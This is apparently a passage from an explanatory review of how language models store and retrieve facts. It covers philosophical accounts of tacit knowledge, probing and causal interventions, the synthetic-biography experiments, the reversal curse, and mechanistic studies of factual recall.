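where QᵀQ picks out the part of the state that carries the variable and I − QᵀQ picks out everything else. In the example, Q is the direction (1, 1)/√2. Researchers don't normally know Q beforehand. A method called *distributed alignment search* finds it by training: it adjusts Q until the network's outputs after the intervention match the causal model's predictions as closely as possible.

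Because the search is optimized for a high score, a good result on the pairs used for the search is weak evidence, and researchers need to test it on other pairs. The mixed state may also be one that no ordinary input produces, so the intervention might work by a route the network doesn't normally use, as can happen with steering. Huang and colleagues use such variables to predict whether a model's answers to new kinds of input will be correct.

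### Why knowledge might require internal structure

The reasons given so far for examining a model's internal mechanism have been practical. Some philosophers have also argued that a certain kind of knowledge consists partly in having the right internal structure, so two systems that behave the same way could differ in what they know.

The argument began with human language. Noam Chomsky held that speakers have *tacit knowledge* of grammatical rules that guide their speech even though they can't state them. Quine objected that many different sets of rules fit the same speech, and asked what could make one of them the set a speaker really follows. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) gives a similar example for networks. A classifier that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform equally to a rule about pointed and floppy ears and to one about slitted and round pupils.

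Gareth Evans answered with an imaginary language of ten names and ten predicates, which combine into a hundred sentences. One speaker learns each sentence separately, while another has a state for each of the twenty words and combines them. Both understand all hundred sentences, but if the second speaker forgets a name, they also lose the ten sentences that contain it. For Evans, tacitly knowing what a word means is a disposition, provided that a single underlying state explains the speaker's grasp of every sentence containing that word. This resembles Lewis's view that a disposition needs a causal basis.

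Martin Davies agreed that there must be a common cause, but he stated the requirement in terms of components instead of assigning a disposition to each word. His version applies to any pattern in a system's inputs and outputs. He calls a process "causally systematic" relative to a pattern if one component mediates all the input-output transitions that fit the pattern.

Budding illustrates this with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". In one version, a single component handles every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, whatever its wording. In another, each sentence has its own path to the answer. Both versions get every sentence right, but changing the component in the first changes the answers to all the Eiffel Tower sentences, while changing a path in the second affects only one. Davies gives the same reply to Quine, that interventions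 can reveal which structure a system has even when its behaviour can't.

Whether the Oasis model meets the requirement depends on the pattern being considered. One component might mediate the model's answers to every question that starts from the band, while nothing connects those answers to its answer to the question that starts from the club. The model would then be causally systematic relative to the first pattern, but not relative to the wider one that covers both directions. On this account, whether the model knows the fact has no single answer unless the pattern is specified.

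Davies himself denied that neural networks with distributed representations could have tacit knowledge. Besides a common cause, he required that the system's inputs and outputs have meanings, which Budding takes to be unproblematic for text. Inputs with similar meanings must also share some physical property that sends them all to the same component. According to Davies, networks lack such a property because the activity that stands for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the activity that stands for it in "a cup of coffee".

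Budding replies that tacit knowledge does not require an identical property. In a transformer, inputs with similar meanings produce vectors that are close together, and this closeness can lead the network to process them in the same way. Davies's example is easier for a transformer than Budding suggests, because the token "coffee" starts with the same vector in both phrases (apart from information about its position, in some designs). The vectors become different as later layers mix in the context. Budding's weaker requirement matters more when two sentences share a meaning but use different words.

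Closeness doesn't guarantee a common cause, however, because a network can process two nearby vectors very differently. Whether the network has a common cause has to be tested by experiment. Budding's evidence comes from work by Meng and colleagues in 2022 on GPT-J, an early open model. They altered one feed-forward block so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly didn't affect unrelated facts, as we would expect on Davies's account if the block is a common cause.

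This evidence seems suggestive rather than strong, and Budding calls it preliminary. The edits did not always carry over to paraphrases, and they sometimes changed other facts. She also reports that Hase and colleagues (2023) could edit facts about equally well at locations other than those where tracing had placed them. An edit can also succeed by adding a strong new signal at a point that all the paraphrases pass through. That would show that the paraphrases share a path, but not that the model stored the original fact there.

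### Whether dispositions are enough

Many philosophers deny that belief requires any such structure. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), which asks whether AI systems have beliefs and desires, reviews the main positions, including two that set no conditions on a system's internal workings. On Robert Stalnaker's dispositional account, people believe P if they tend to act in ways that would get them what they want if P and their other beliefs were true. Daniel Dennett and other interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well.

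A dispositional account of belief can handle the difference between recall and use. A model that adds the Boardwalk club to an Oasis fan's walk acts as if the band played there, so it has part of what believing that involves, even if it never mentions the gig. A model that names the club in a quiz but leaves it off the walk has a different part. Eric Schwitzgebel, who includes conscious experience among the dispositions that make up belief, treats systems with only some of these dispositions as borderline cases. Calling the model a borderline case appears to fit it better than insisting that it either believes the fact or doesn't.

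The account can derive beliefs from behaviour only by assuming something about desires. A wrong answer counts against the belief if the model is aiming to answer correctly, but not if it is aiming to withhold the answer. Harding and Sharadin's test for "trying" was meant to address this difficulty.

The usual objection to a purely behavioural account involves a system that works like an enormous table, with a separate entry for every question anyone might ask. Its answers match those of a system whose answers share a common cause, so the account has to count both as believers. Defenders can reply that belief involves more dispositions than the table has. If a believer learns that the gig was elsewhere, all its related answers should change, whereas correcting one entry in the table changes only one answer.

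I think this reply largely concedes the practical point.

A dispositionalist who counts responses to retraining among the relevant dispositions calls for the same experiment as Davies and expects the same result. They still disagree about whether the common cause is part of the belief or only the best explanation of it.

Representationalists specify the conditions by internal mechanism. On Jerry Fodor's version, beliefs are internal states that have meaning, cause behaviour, and mostly obey the generalisations of everyday psychology. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents can meet even this standard. Their main example is a set of simulated characters that Park and colleagues built around GPT-3.5 in 2023, each with a file of observations and goals in plain English. The sentences in the file have meanings and affect what the character does.

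That argument doesn't extend easily to stored facts. The program gives the language model sentences from the file as input, so a character that uses them is reading them rather than recalling them from the model's parameters. It is much harder to establish whether something in the parameters plays the role of the sentence "Oasis first played at the Boardwalk", and doing so requires the kind of experiment described above.

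*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes a research programme that draws on both traditions. It aims to explain AI systems by their attitudes to whole propositions, such as believing that the Golden Gate Bridge is large, and not only by which concepts are active. If "kill" and "humans" are active, the system could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Similarly, active features for Oasis and the Boardwalk don't show whether the model represents the club as the band's first venue or as a place the band never played.

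He distinguishes dispositional attitudes, which a network would hold in its weights, from occurrent ones, which would appear in its activations while it runs. His long-term goal is a *thought log*, a running list of a system's most relevant attitudes. For the Oasis model, such a log might show an active judgement about the first gig when a user asks about the band, but not when the user asks about the club. If other evidence showed that the weights held the fact, this would suggest that the model had failed to retrieve it.

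No current method comes close to producing this log, as Chalmers acknowledges. Causal tracing, which finds the activations that restore an answer after a researcher corrupts the input, works on one known fact at a time. Training a probe requires knowing in advance which propositions are true. Sparse autoencoders can find unexpected features, but these mostly represent concepts rather than propositions. Chalmers also notes that a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome still doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with the tower's name, which suggests that the edit changed something narrower than the proposition.

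Chalmers accepts that an algorithmic explanation will often predict a system's behaviour better than a propositional one. He still defends propositional explanations because people can understand them and because they capture reasons and generalisations that an algorithm may obscure.

### When several mechanisms fit the evidence

Quine's problem about rules can arise again inside the network. Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute this, such as checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or checking separately for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first".

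The researchers tested two candidate algorithms on the network, and it implemented both with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. Each algorithm could also be mapped onto several parts of the network. They then worked in the opposite order, finding parts of the network that reproduced its outputs on their own and then interpreting them. Many parts reproduced the outputs without error, and each had several valid interpretations.

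Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues reply in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that researchers can choose the description of a network that suits their purpose, just as biologists describe the same organism in terms of organs, cells or molecules without supposing that only one description is right. This is reasonable when the descriptions are at different levels, but it doesn't fully answer Méloux and colleagues, who held the purpose and the level fixed and still found explanations with different causal paths.

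Méloux and colleagues discuss a more pragmatic reply, that an explanation need only predict behaviour or allow people to change it. If two specifications give the same predictions about when the model will recall the Boardwalk, it may not matter which is true. The difficulty arises when they give the same predictions for every intervention tried so far but different ones for the next. For example, a person who wants to remove a fact needs to know whether it reaches the output by one path or three.

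These networks are also far smaller than language models, where a wrong mapping could be either more or less likely to pass the tests. Exclusive-or has only four possible inputs, so there are only 16 ordered pairs to test with, whereas questions about countries supply thousands of pairs that could rule out a wrong mapping. But a large network has many more places where a wrong mapping might happen to fit. It is probably sensible to report every specification that passes the same tests and to rely most on the predictions they share.

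### Information that the model does not use

The other main objection is that a probe, often the easiest way to propose a mapping, can read information that the model never uses. Belinkov (2021) describes this in *Probing Classifiers* as a disconnect between the probe and the model.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) shows how much a model's output can differ from what can be decoded from its scores, using a model that always gives the same answer. Suppose the model scores "Wembley" 10 for every band, and scores "the Boardwalk" 5 for Oasis and 0 for every other band. If it always picks the answer with the highest score, it never picks the Boardwalk, but a probe that reads the Boardwalk's score can identify perfectly when that answer is right. Adding 6 to that score for every band would correct the answer for Oasis, with 11 against 10, and leave the other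 answers unchanged.

The information in this example survives right up to the final scores and disappears only when the model picks a word. In general, if Z is the correct answer, R the model's final state, S its scores and Ẑ the answer it picks, then

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ),

where H measures the uncertainty that remains about Z. Each step can lose information about the correct answer but can't add any. A probe on the final state may therefore do better than the model's own answer without revealing which step went wrong.

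Experiments on trained networks have also found a gap between what a probe can read from activations and what affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects in images. In the last layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the positions covering the objects, but replacing the activations there had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at those positions changed the answer, although a probe recovered little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared features that a probe relied on with features that affected a language model's behaviour. Removing features in both groups changed the model's output substantially more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on.

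Philosophers have also treated use as a requirement for belief. According to Williams and colleagues, Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argued that a state carrying information about truth counts as a belief only if it drives behaviour appropriate to its content. Researchers who later probed for truth responded by adding interventions. Chalmers similarly notes that theories of what a state represents appeal both to the information it carries and to how the system uses it, and that neither is widely thought sufficient alone.

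Interventions can't simply replace probes, because a change in the output doesn't show what the altered activations represented. In the counting networks, for example, the middle-layer positions may have passed on an intermediate signal instead of the count. An interchange intervention gives better evidence of what the activations represent when its pairs of inputs distinguish between the rival interpretations, as the prompts about France and Germany do.

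The objection is also weaker against claims about storage than against claims about use. An intervention can show that a model does not use a piece of information, but only for the inputs tested. The same information might determine the answer to a differently worded question, so a probe's success can still be a good reason to look for an input that elicits the fact.

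## How training decides which questions will retrieve a fact

The form in which a model learned a fact limits the questions that later retrieve it, so the training data offers a clue to which inputs will elicit it. This is hard to establish with an ordinary model. If a model can name Abraham Lincoln's birthplace, it may have extracted the fact from a biography, or its training data may have included the same question and answer from a quiz site. Researchers who invent the facts and write the training text know everything the model was trained on. They can also change one feature of the text at a time to test whether that feature affects recall.

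### Invented biographies

In Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people. Each had a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and city of work. The researchers drew these at random, except that the employer determined the city of work, so a model could not infer someone's university from their birthplace. They wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing each sentence from about 50 wordings.

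The researchers trained a small GPT-2-type model, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on everyone's biographies. They then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on a smaller set of questions and answers about half of the people, with questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They tested it by asking the same questions about the other half. The model had been trained on these people's biographies but not on questions about them, so it could answer only by extracting the facts from the biographies.

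In the basic version, each person had one biography and the six sentences always came in the same order. The model memorised the text almost perfectly. As it read a biography, it predicted the first token of each attribute correctly over 99% of the time. Yet it answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half. Allen-Zhu and Li tried models with up to 682 million parameters, up to 1,350 passes through the biographies and many fine-tuning settings, and none of these solved the problem. Changing the biographies did:

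| Training text | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One biography, fixed order | 9.7% |
| One biography, random order | 4.4% |
| Same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| Five wordings, random orders | 96.6% |
| One biography, fixed order, with questions about half of the people included from the start | 86.6% |

Even in the basic version, the model gave the right birth date 33% of the time, probably because the date always came right after the name. Some of its other correct answers may have been guesses, since answering "New York" to every question about where someone works would be right 13.7% of the time.

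A fact may not need many wordings if training includes questions from the start. In that case, shown in the last row of the table, one biography per person was nearly enough. The model first learned the facts about half of the people from questions about them, then gradually learned to connect what it had stored with the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying for a test from past papers. Early questions and varied biographies both seem to make the model store facts in a form that questions can retrieve.

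The researchers report similar results in later work with a one-billion-parameter model and 20 million invented people. They also cite another group that confirmed the findings with Llama-7B, a model already trained on ordinary text.

### Where the attribute becomes readable

Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes on the model's last layer to find out what the varied biographies had changed inside it. They gave the model a biography and tested whether a probe could predict each attribute at six positions, each just before one of the attributes appeared.

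With one biography per person, a probe could predict the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from everything that came before it, including the person's name, birth date and university. A question that supplies only the name leaves out most of those details. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, probes could predict all six attributes almost perfectly at the earliest position, before any attribute had appeared.

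A second set of probes used only the person's full name as input. Across the training sets, their accuracy closely tracked that of the fine-tuned models' answers. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a question can retrieve an attribute when training has attached it to the person's name, meaning that a nearly linear probe can read the attribute from the model's state once the name has appeared.

Probes can detect information that a model doesn't use, but this is less of a concern here because changing the training text changed both the probes' accuracy and the model's answers. But the researchers did not alter the model's internal state at the name to see whether its answer would change, so varied text might also improve recall in some other way.

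The attachment also depends on what the model reads about other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five reworded and shuffled biographies, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about these celebrities. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own biographies had not changed. In a more realistic version, with biographies written by a Llama model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Adding general text from books and Wikipedia instead did not produce a similar gain. It seems that a model can learn to attach facts to names from people with several biographies, then do the same for people it has read about only once.

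### How the attachment forms

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked this process during training. They trained an eight-layer model with 44 million parameters on similar biographies and tested it on each person using wordings it had not seen for that person.

The model first learned general statistics, such as how common each university was. Its performance then stayed flat, at the level of an ideal model that knew nothing about any individual. It began to learn facts about particular people only after this plateau, which lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people.

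Zucchet and colleagues explain the plateau by the way training corrects errors. Suppose the model predicts the wrong employer for Anya. To improve what the model stores about her, the correction has to travel back from the employer's position to her name through the attention weights that link the two. Before those weights develop, most of the correction goes to irrelevant words.

They tested this by saving a model's attention patterns at several points in its training and imposing them on a new model as it trained from scratch. The new model had no plateau when the patterns came from after the first model's plateau. It learned more slowly with patterns from very early in training than with untrained ones, probably because early attention is stronger on the words that indicate the attribute type than on the name. This is causal evidence that attention to the name controls how quickly the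 model learns individual facts, at least in a small model with simple text.

Further training can also destroy facts. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the model on new people, its performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a toy network without attention showed the same collapse. The researchers therefore attribute most of the damage to the feed-forward layers, where they think the facts are stored. If so, the model has lost the old facts, and asking about them differently would not retrieve them. Mixing old biographies into the new data reduced the final loss but did not prevent the initial drop.

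### Classifying and comparing

Part 3.2 of Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2023) tests what a model can do with facts it recalls well. Some models could give a person's full birth date but often failed when asked only for the year. In the training text, the month and day always came before the year, so the model may have associated the year with them rather than with the name. The probes in Part 3.1 can't show whether this happened, because for birth dates they tested only the month.

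For the harder tests, the researchers took models that could recall birth dates almost perfectly, fine-tuned them to say whether a person was born in an even-numbered month, and tested them on other people. After 10,000 training examples, accuracy was 75.9%, compared with 50% for guessing, even though the task only requires sorting twelve months into two groups. When a model had learned to write out the month before answering, accuracy was 94.2%.

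The model did worse on comparisons. Allen-Zhu and Li invented a ranking of 100 subjects of study by "luckiness" and asked which of two people had the luckier one. With training data from 50,000 people, the model answered correctly 53.9% of the time, barely above the 50.5% expected by chance. When it wrote out both subjects first, its accuracy rose to 99.6%. Training on examples with the subjects written out did little to improve its accuracy when it had to answer directly.

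The result of the month test depends partly on the amount of training, since direct answers reached 95.3% accuracy with 50,000 training examples. Still, the test shows that a model that has learned to attach a fact to a name can't necessarily use that fact to answer every question about it, even when the question needs only one simple operation and no second stored fact.

### The reversal curse

All the biographies in Part 3.1 began with the person's name, so Allen-Zhu and Li could also test the reverse search by giving the model all six attributes and asking for the person. Accuracy was close to zero, even when the model only had to give a first name, and varying the biographies did not help. Accuracy improved only when the training text put some of the attributes before the name.

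Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found the same failure in much larger models and named it. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models, including the largest, with 175 billion parameters, on invented facts, for example that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". The name always came first for 30 facts, the description always came first for another 30, and a further 30 appeared in both orders so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible. Each fact had 30 paraphrases in each order used.

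The largest model then answered new questions about the facts:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is partly due to the scoring, which required an exact match, and descriptions are harder to match exactly than names. The paraphrases did not help with reverse questions because they all kept the original order. Training on varied wordings therefore helps a model answer reworded questions, but not questions that reverse the order of the fact.

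A model could score zero even if training had created a weak link from the description to the name, because other names could still be more probable. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the same data. In 12 training runs across four sizes of GPT-3, they found no statistically significant difference. This suggests that training created no usable link, although 30 facts per run might be too few to detect a very small effect.

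They also ran a control in which the prompt contained the statement, preceded by three worked examples. Every size of GPT-3 scored 100% at reversing it, except the smallest, which scored 96.67% on one of the two orders. The models could therefore reverse a statement in the prompt and failed only when they had to retrieve it from their parameters.

The evidence from natural training data is less clear. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. This produced 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they gave GPT-4 the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded for 33% of the pairs, even though they counted one correct answer in ten attempts as success. This comparison exaggerates the gap because it includes only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent. The researchers also did not know what GPT-4 had been trained on. Training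 to protect private individuals is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent. Berglund and colleagues also cite Grosse and colleagues, who estimated how much each training example affected the answers of models with up to 52 billion parameters. Examples that stated a fact in the same order as the question had far more influence than examples that stated it in the reverse order.

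A reverse question is a fair test only if the original fact supports its answer. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two names in a statement doesn't always produce a valid inverse. Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, but it doesn't follow that the Boardwalk's first gig was by Oasis. A tester has to ask which band played its first gig there, and should also accept any other band that did.

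### Why the reverse link is missing

Berglund and colleagues suggest that each training update depends only on the current prediction, not on what the model may need to predict later. When a model learns to predict B after A, the update changes its representation of A to carry information about B. Nothing in that update trains its representation of B to carry information about A.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove a version of this for a transformer with one layer. They assume that its attention is fixed and that the vector for "wife" is the exact opposite of the vector for "husband". If the model learns only statements such as "Alice's husband is Bob", then for any other woman in the data, such as Carol,

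score(Alice | Bob's wife) − score(Carol | Bob's wife) = 0.

The model has no reason to prefer Alice. Surprisingly, Ma and colleagues could change this by adding statements that contain no information about who is married to whom, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". A simplified example with two people shows why. Each entry in the table is the strength of the link from an input to an answer, and x is the missing reverse link:

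| | Input: Alice | Input: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Answer: Alice | 1 | x |
| Answer: Bob | 1 | 1 |

Under the assumptions of the proof, training favours the table with the smallest sum of singular values, a rough measure of how complicated the table is. This sum is √5 (about 2.24) when x = 0 and 2 when x = 1, so training favours adding the reverse link. Without the identity statements, only the link from Alice to Bob has to be 1, and the sum is smallest when all the other links are 0.

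The identity statements raised success on reverse questions from nearly zero to 50% in an already trained one-billion-parameter model. If this result holds more widely, Allen-Zhu and Li were too pessimistic in concluding that left-to-right models can answer reverse questions only if the training data presents the facts in reverse.

Other remedies train the model in the missing direction. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, train on each text both forwards and backwards while keeping names intact, and report far better results on reversal tasks for the same amount of computation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) finds that the training objective also matters. GLM, a model trained partly by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%, and a new fine-tuning method raised Llama's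 score by about 70 percentage points.

A model that answers in both directions may still not have a single record of the fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, repeated the reversal tests with Gemma-3 4B, a small open model from Google. Ordinary fine-tuning gave almost no correct reverse answers. They then showed the model each statement with parts hidden, followed by the full statement, so that it sometimes had to predict the name from the description. This raised accuracy to 45.0% on facts about invented celebrities and 16.7% on comparisons between nonsense words. When they never hid the name, accuracy fell to 0%.

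Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the model's internal states for a fact and its reverse. The two remained far apart, and a linear probe could not distinguish the difference between them from the difference between two unrelated facts. They conclude that the model probably stores the two directions as separate entries. They measured the distances on only 20 facts, and the entries could still be linked nonlinearly. If they are right, someone who wants to remove a fact may have to remove both entries.

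In Coda-Forno and colleagues' tests, BERT-Large scored 86.4% on the celebrity facts. BERT is an older type of model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. The result also conflicts with a claim by Allen-Zhu and Li, who doubted that this design would help because their own BERT-like model tended to link "Bellevue" with "WA" instead of linking either with the person. BERT-Large had already learned from ordinary text, and its fine-tuning data presented many other facts in both directions, which may account for the difference.

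### Frequency and language

In natural text, frequent facts tend to appear in more wordings and more often in both directions. But most names are rare, and a few account for a large share of all mentions. Golovneva and colleagues argue that this skew is why the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens.

Zucchet and colleagues separated two effects of frequency by varying how often each invented person appeared. Mentioning some people much more often than others shortened the plateau, because the model could develop the necessary attention patterns from the people it saw often. However, it then learned facts about the rare people more slowly. Training on a subset of the people first and then on everyone gave better results than treating everyone equally throughout. The two effects may also partly explain the celebrity effect. Frequent facts help the model develop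 a general way of retrieving facts, but it still has to store each rare fact separately.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested GPT-4 in 2023 without letting it write out its reasoning. It was right 71.1% of the time when comparing the birth dates of people born between 1900 and 1950, but only 52.3% of the time for those born between 1900 and 1910. They suggest that this was another effect of frequency, because the training data contained less about the earlier group. Birth dates within a single decade are also closer together, which may make them harder to compare.

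The evidence on language is more limited. Allen-Zhu and Li mention that adding French translations of the English biographies raised accuracy to about 40%, so a translation can work as another wording. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) identifies neurons associated with the same facts in several languages, including in Llama 3, and tests them by suppressing or strengthening their activity. Shared neurons could let a French question retrieve a fact learned in English. But web training text may have included the fact in both languages, so this doesn't show that a model trained on a fact in only one language can answer in another. Testing that would require invented facts, each included in the training text in only one language.

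### A rule about wording and a rule about attachment

These experiments support the input-output condition that a question will probably retrieve a fact if training required the model to predict the answer from the subject named in the question, in several wordings and orders. Under this condition, a model trained on varied biographies should answer new questions about a named person but fail to identify a person from their attributes. Applying the condition doesn't require access to the model's activations, but it does require knowledge of the training text, which developers of commercial models rarely release.

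The rule is incomplete if it refers only to the text about the fact in question, because accuracy rose sharply in the celebrity experiment even though that text was unchanged. A more accurate rule would also cover similar facts about other people, questions included early in training and, if Ma and colleagues are right, statements that contain no new information. It would still be an input-output condition, but a long one, and nobody would have thought to include the last item without a theory of what happens inside the model.

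The mechanistic condition is shorter. Training must have attached the attribute to the name in the question. This explains why rewording and celebrities both help, and why a question about the club may not retrieve a fact attached to the band. Researchers can also test the condition on a trained model without knowing its training data. However, the tests with even-numbered months show that it applies to recall but not to every kind of use. The evidence for it also comes largely from probes in small models.

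## How a transformer looks up a fact, step by step

A probe can show that an attribute has become readable from a model's activations at a name, but not how it got there or how it reaches the answer. To find out, researchers have run short prompts through models and read or changed the activations. A typical prompt is "The Colosseum is in the country of", which a model should complete with "Italy".

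Attention reaches only the current word and earlier ones, so the model computes its state at "Colosseum" without information about the question. The same state has to work if the sentence continues with "opened in the year" instead. The model predicts the answer at the last word, "of", whose starting vector contains nothing about Rome. The model must therefore retrieve what it stores about the Colosseum and then move the right part of it to the last position.

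### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Much of the stored information seems to come from the feed-forward layers. Mor Geva, Roei Schuster and colleagues proposed in 2021 that each of these layers works as a memory made of keys and values. Leaving out constant terms, the layer's output for a state x is

FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V.

Each row of K is a key, and the corresponding row of V is its value. Multiplying x by Kᵀ gives one number per key, which measures how well the state matches that key. The function f sets negative matches to zero, or close to it. Multiplying by V then adds up the values, each in proportion to its match.

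A toy case shows how this works. The amphitheatre in Rome shares its name with a concert hall in Las Vegas. Suppose that the model's state has only four numbers, which stand for "ancient monument", "concert hall", "Italy" and "United States". At the word "Colosseum" the state is x = (3, 1, 0, 0), and the layer has two keys:

| Key | Value | Match with x | After f |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 6 − 1 = 5 | 5 |
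| (−1, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | −3 + 2 = −1 | 0 |

The layer outputs 5 × (0, 0, 1, 0) = (0, 0, 5, 0). Adding this to the old state gives (3, 1, 5, 0), which now contains "Italy".

If the text had mentioned a pop concert just before, the state might have been (2, 2, 0, 0). Both keys would match with a strength of 2, and the layer would add "Italy" and "United States" equally. The parameters are the same in both cases, but in the second the layer retrieves a mixture. Real layers have thousands of keys, and a single number in the state rarely has a meaning anyone can identify. But the toy case shows why retrieval comes in degrees and depends on the whole state at the name, not just on the name itself.

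### Locating the fact with causal tracing

The formula applies to every feed-forward layer, so it doesn't show which layers supply a particular fact. Meng and colleagues, who edited GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, looked for these layers in 2022 with *causal tracing*. It compares three runs of the model:

1. Run the prompt normally and save all the activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject's tokens, so that the model loses the answer.
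3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved state at one position and layer, and measure how much of the answer's probability returns.

Repeating the third run for every position and layer shows which states can restore the answer. Feed-forward layers in the middle of the network stood out at the last token of the subject's name.

However, a restored state may have this effect because it already contains "Italy", or because it identifies the Colosseum again and later layers then look up the country as usual. Causal tracing alone doesn't distinguish between these, because the noise removes both the subject's identity and everything that follows from it.

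### Enrichment, relation and extraction

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied where information moves in a model rather than where it is stored. They used the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, which has 48 layers, and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, which has 28. For each model, they took about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", with the answer "Apple".

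Only attention moves information between positions, so the experiment blocked attention from the last position to chosen earlier words, across a band of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J). Blocking the subject's words in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. Information about the relation reached the last position before information about the subject, even in prompts that put the words in a different order.

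From this and further experiments, Geva and colleagues describe recall in three stages.

**Enrichment.** Early layers add many attributes to the state at the subject's last token. The researchers used the model's own final step to convert the state at each layer into scores for words, then listed the 50 highest-scoring words. For the American footballer Joe Montana, the list included "NFL" and "quarterback". The process is not precise. The list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Jakarta" but also "Bangkok".

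In the upper layers, nearly half of the listed words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, compared with about 4% for GPT-2 and 12% for GPT-J in the subject's starting vectors, averaged over its tokens. In GPT-2, removing the feed-forward output of ten consecutive early layers reduced the share of related words by about 88%, whereas removing the attention output of ten consecutive layers reduced it by less than 30%. This is good evidence that feed-forward layers do most of the enrichment.

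Information about the relation, from words such as "is owned by", reaches the last position. The blocking experiment is the main evidence for this stage. Replacing the states at these words with versions from much earlier layers did less harm than replacing those at the subject, so the relation seems to need little processing before this stage.

**Extraction.** Attention in the upper layers brings the requested attribute from the subject to the last position. In GPT-2, for 68.2% of the prompts, the model's final answer was the highest-scoring word in what at least one attention layer added at the last position. Blocking attention to the subject reduced this share to 30.2%. When extraction occurred, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own state, so attention was selecting one attribute from many rather than just copying the most prominent. Supplying the attention layers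 with an early, less enriched version of the subject reduced extraction by up to 50%, which suggests that extraction depends on the enrichment.

The three stages describe the typical case, but not every case. Nearly a third of the prompts had no such attention layer, and in 31.3% a feed-forward layer produced the answer as its highest-scoring word, sometimes in addition to attention. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2, and 39.3% in GPT-J, the parameters of at least one attention head already linked the subject's tokens to the answer. Attention heads may therefore store part of the fact as well as move information, which would make the fact harder to remove by changing only the feed-forward layers.

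### Adding up weak contributions

According to this account, the last position carries a request for a country, and attention returns the country. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found something less tidy in Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. The final state is a sum, so they could calculate how much each component directly added to the score of each possible answer. They also split each attention head's contribution according to the words it came from. They identified four kinds of component:

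- *Subject heads* take information mainly from the subject and add its attributes, often regardless of the question. One such head still adds "basketball" when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from.
- *Relation heads* take information mainly from the relation and add many answers of the right type, such as a range of countries, regardless of the subject.
- *Mixed heads* take information from both.
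- *Feed-forward layers* at the last position also raise many answers of the right type, without favouring the correct one.

The following invented scores show how these components can produce an answer together:

| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Mixed heads | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Feed-forward layers | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **9** | **5** | **7** |

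If these were the only three words, the totals would give "Italy" a probability of 87%. No single row gives it more than 58%, and the subject heads alone would make "Rome" the most likely. "Italy" has the highest total because it is the only word that is both a country and connected with the Colosseum.

The real model's rankings look like the result of such a sum. After "The Colosseum is in the country of", its three highest-ranked words overall were "Italy", "Albania" and "Rome", in that order. Retrieving only the requested attribute would not explain why a city ranked so high.

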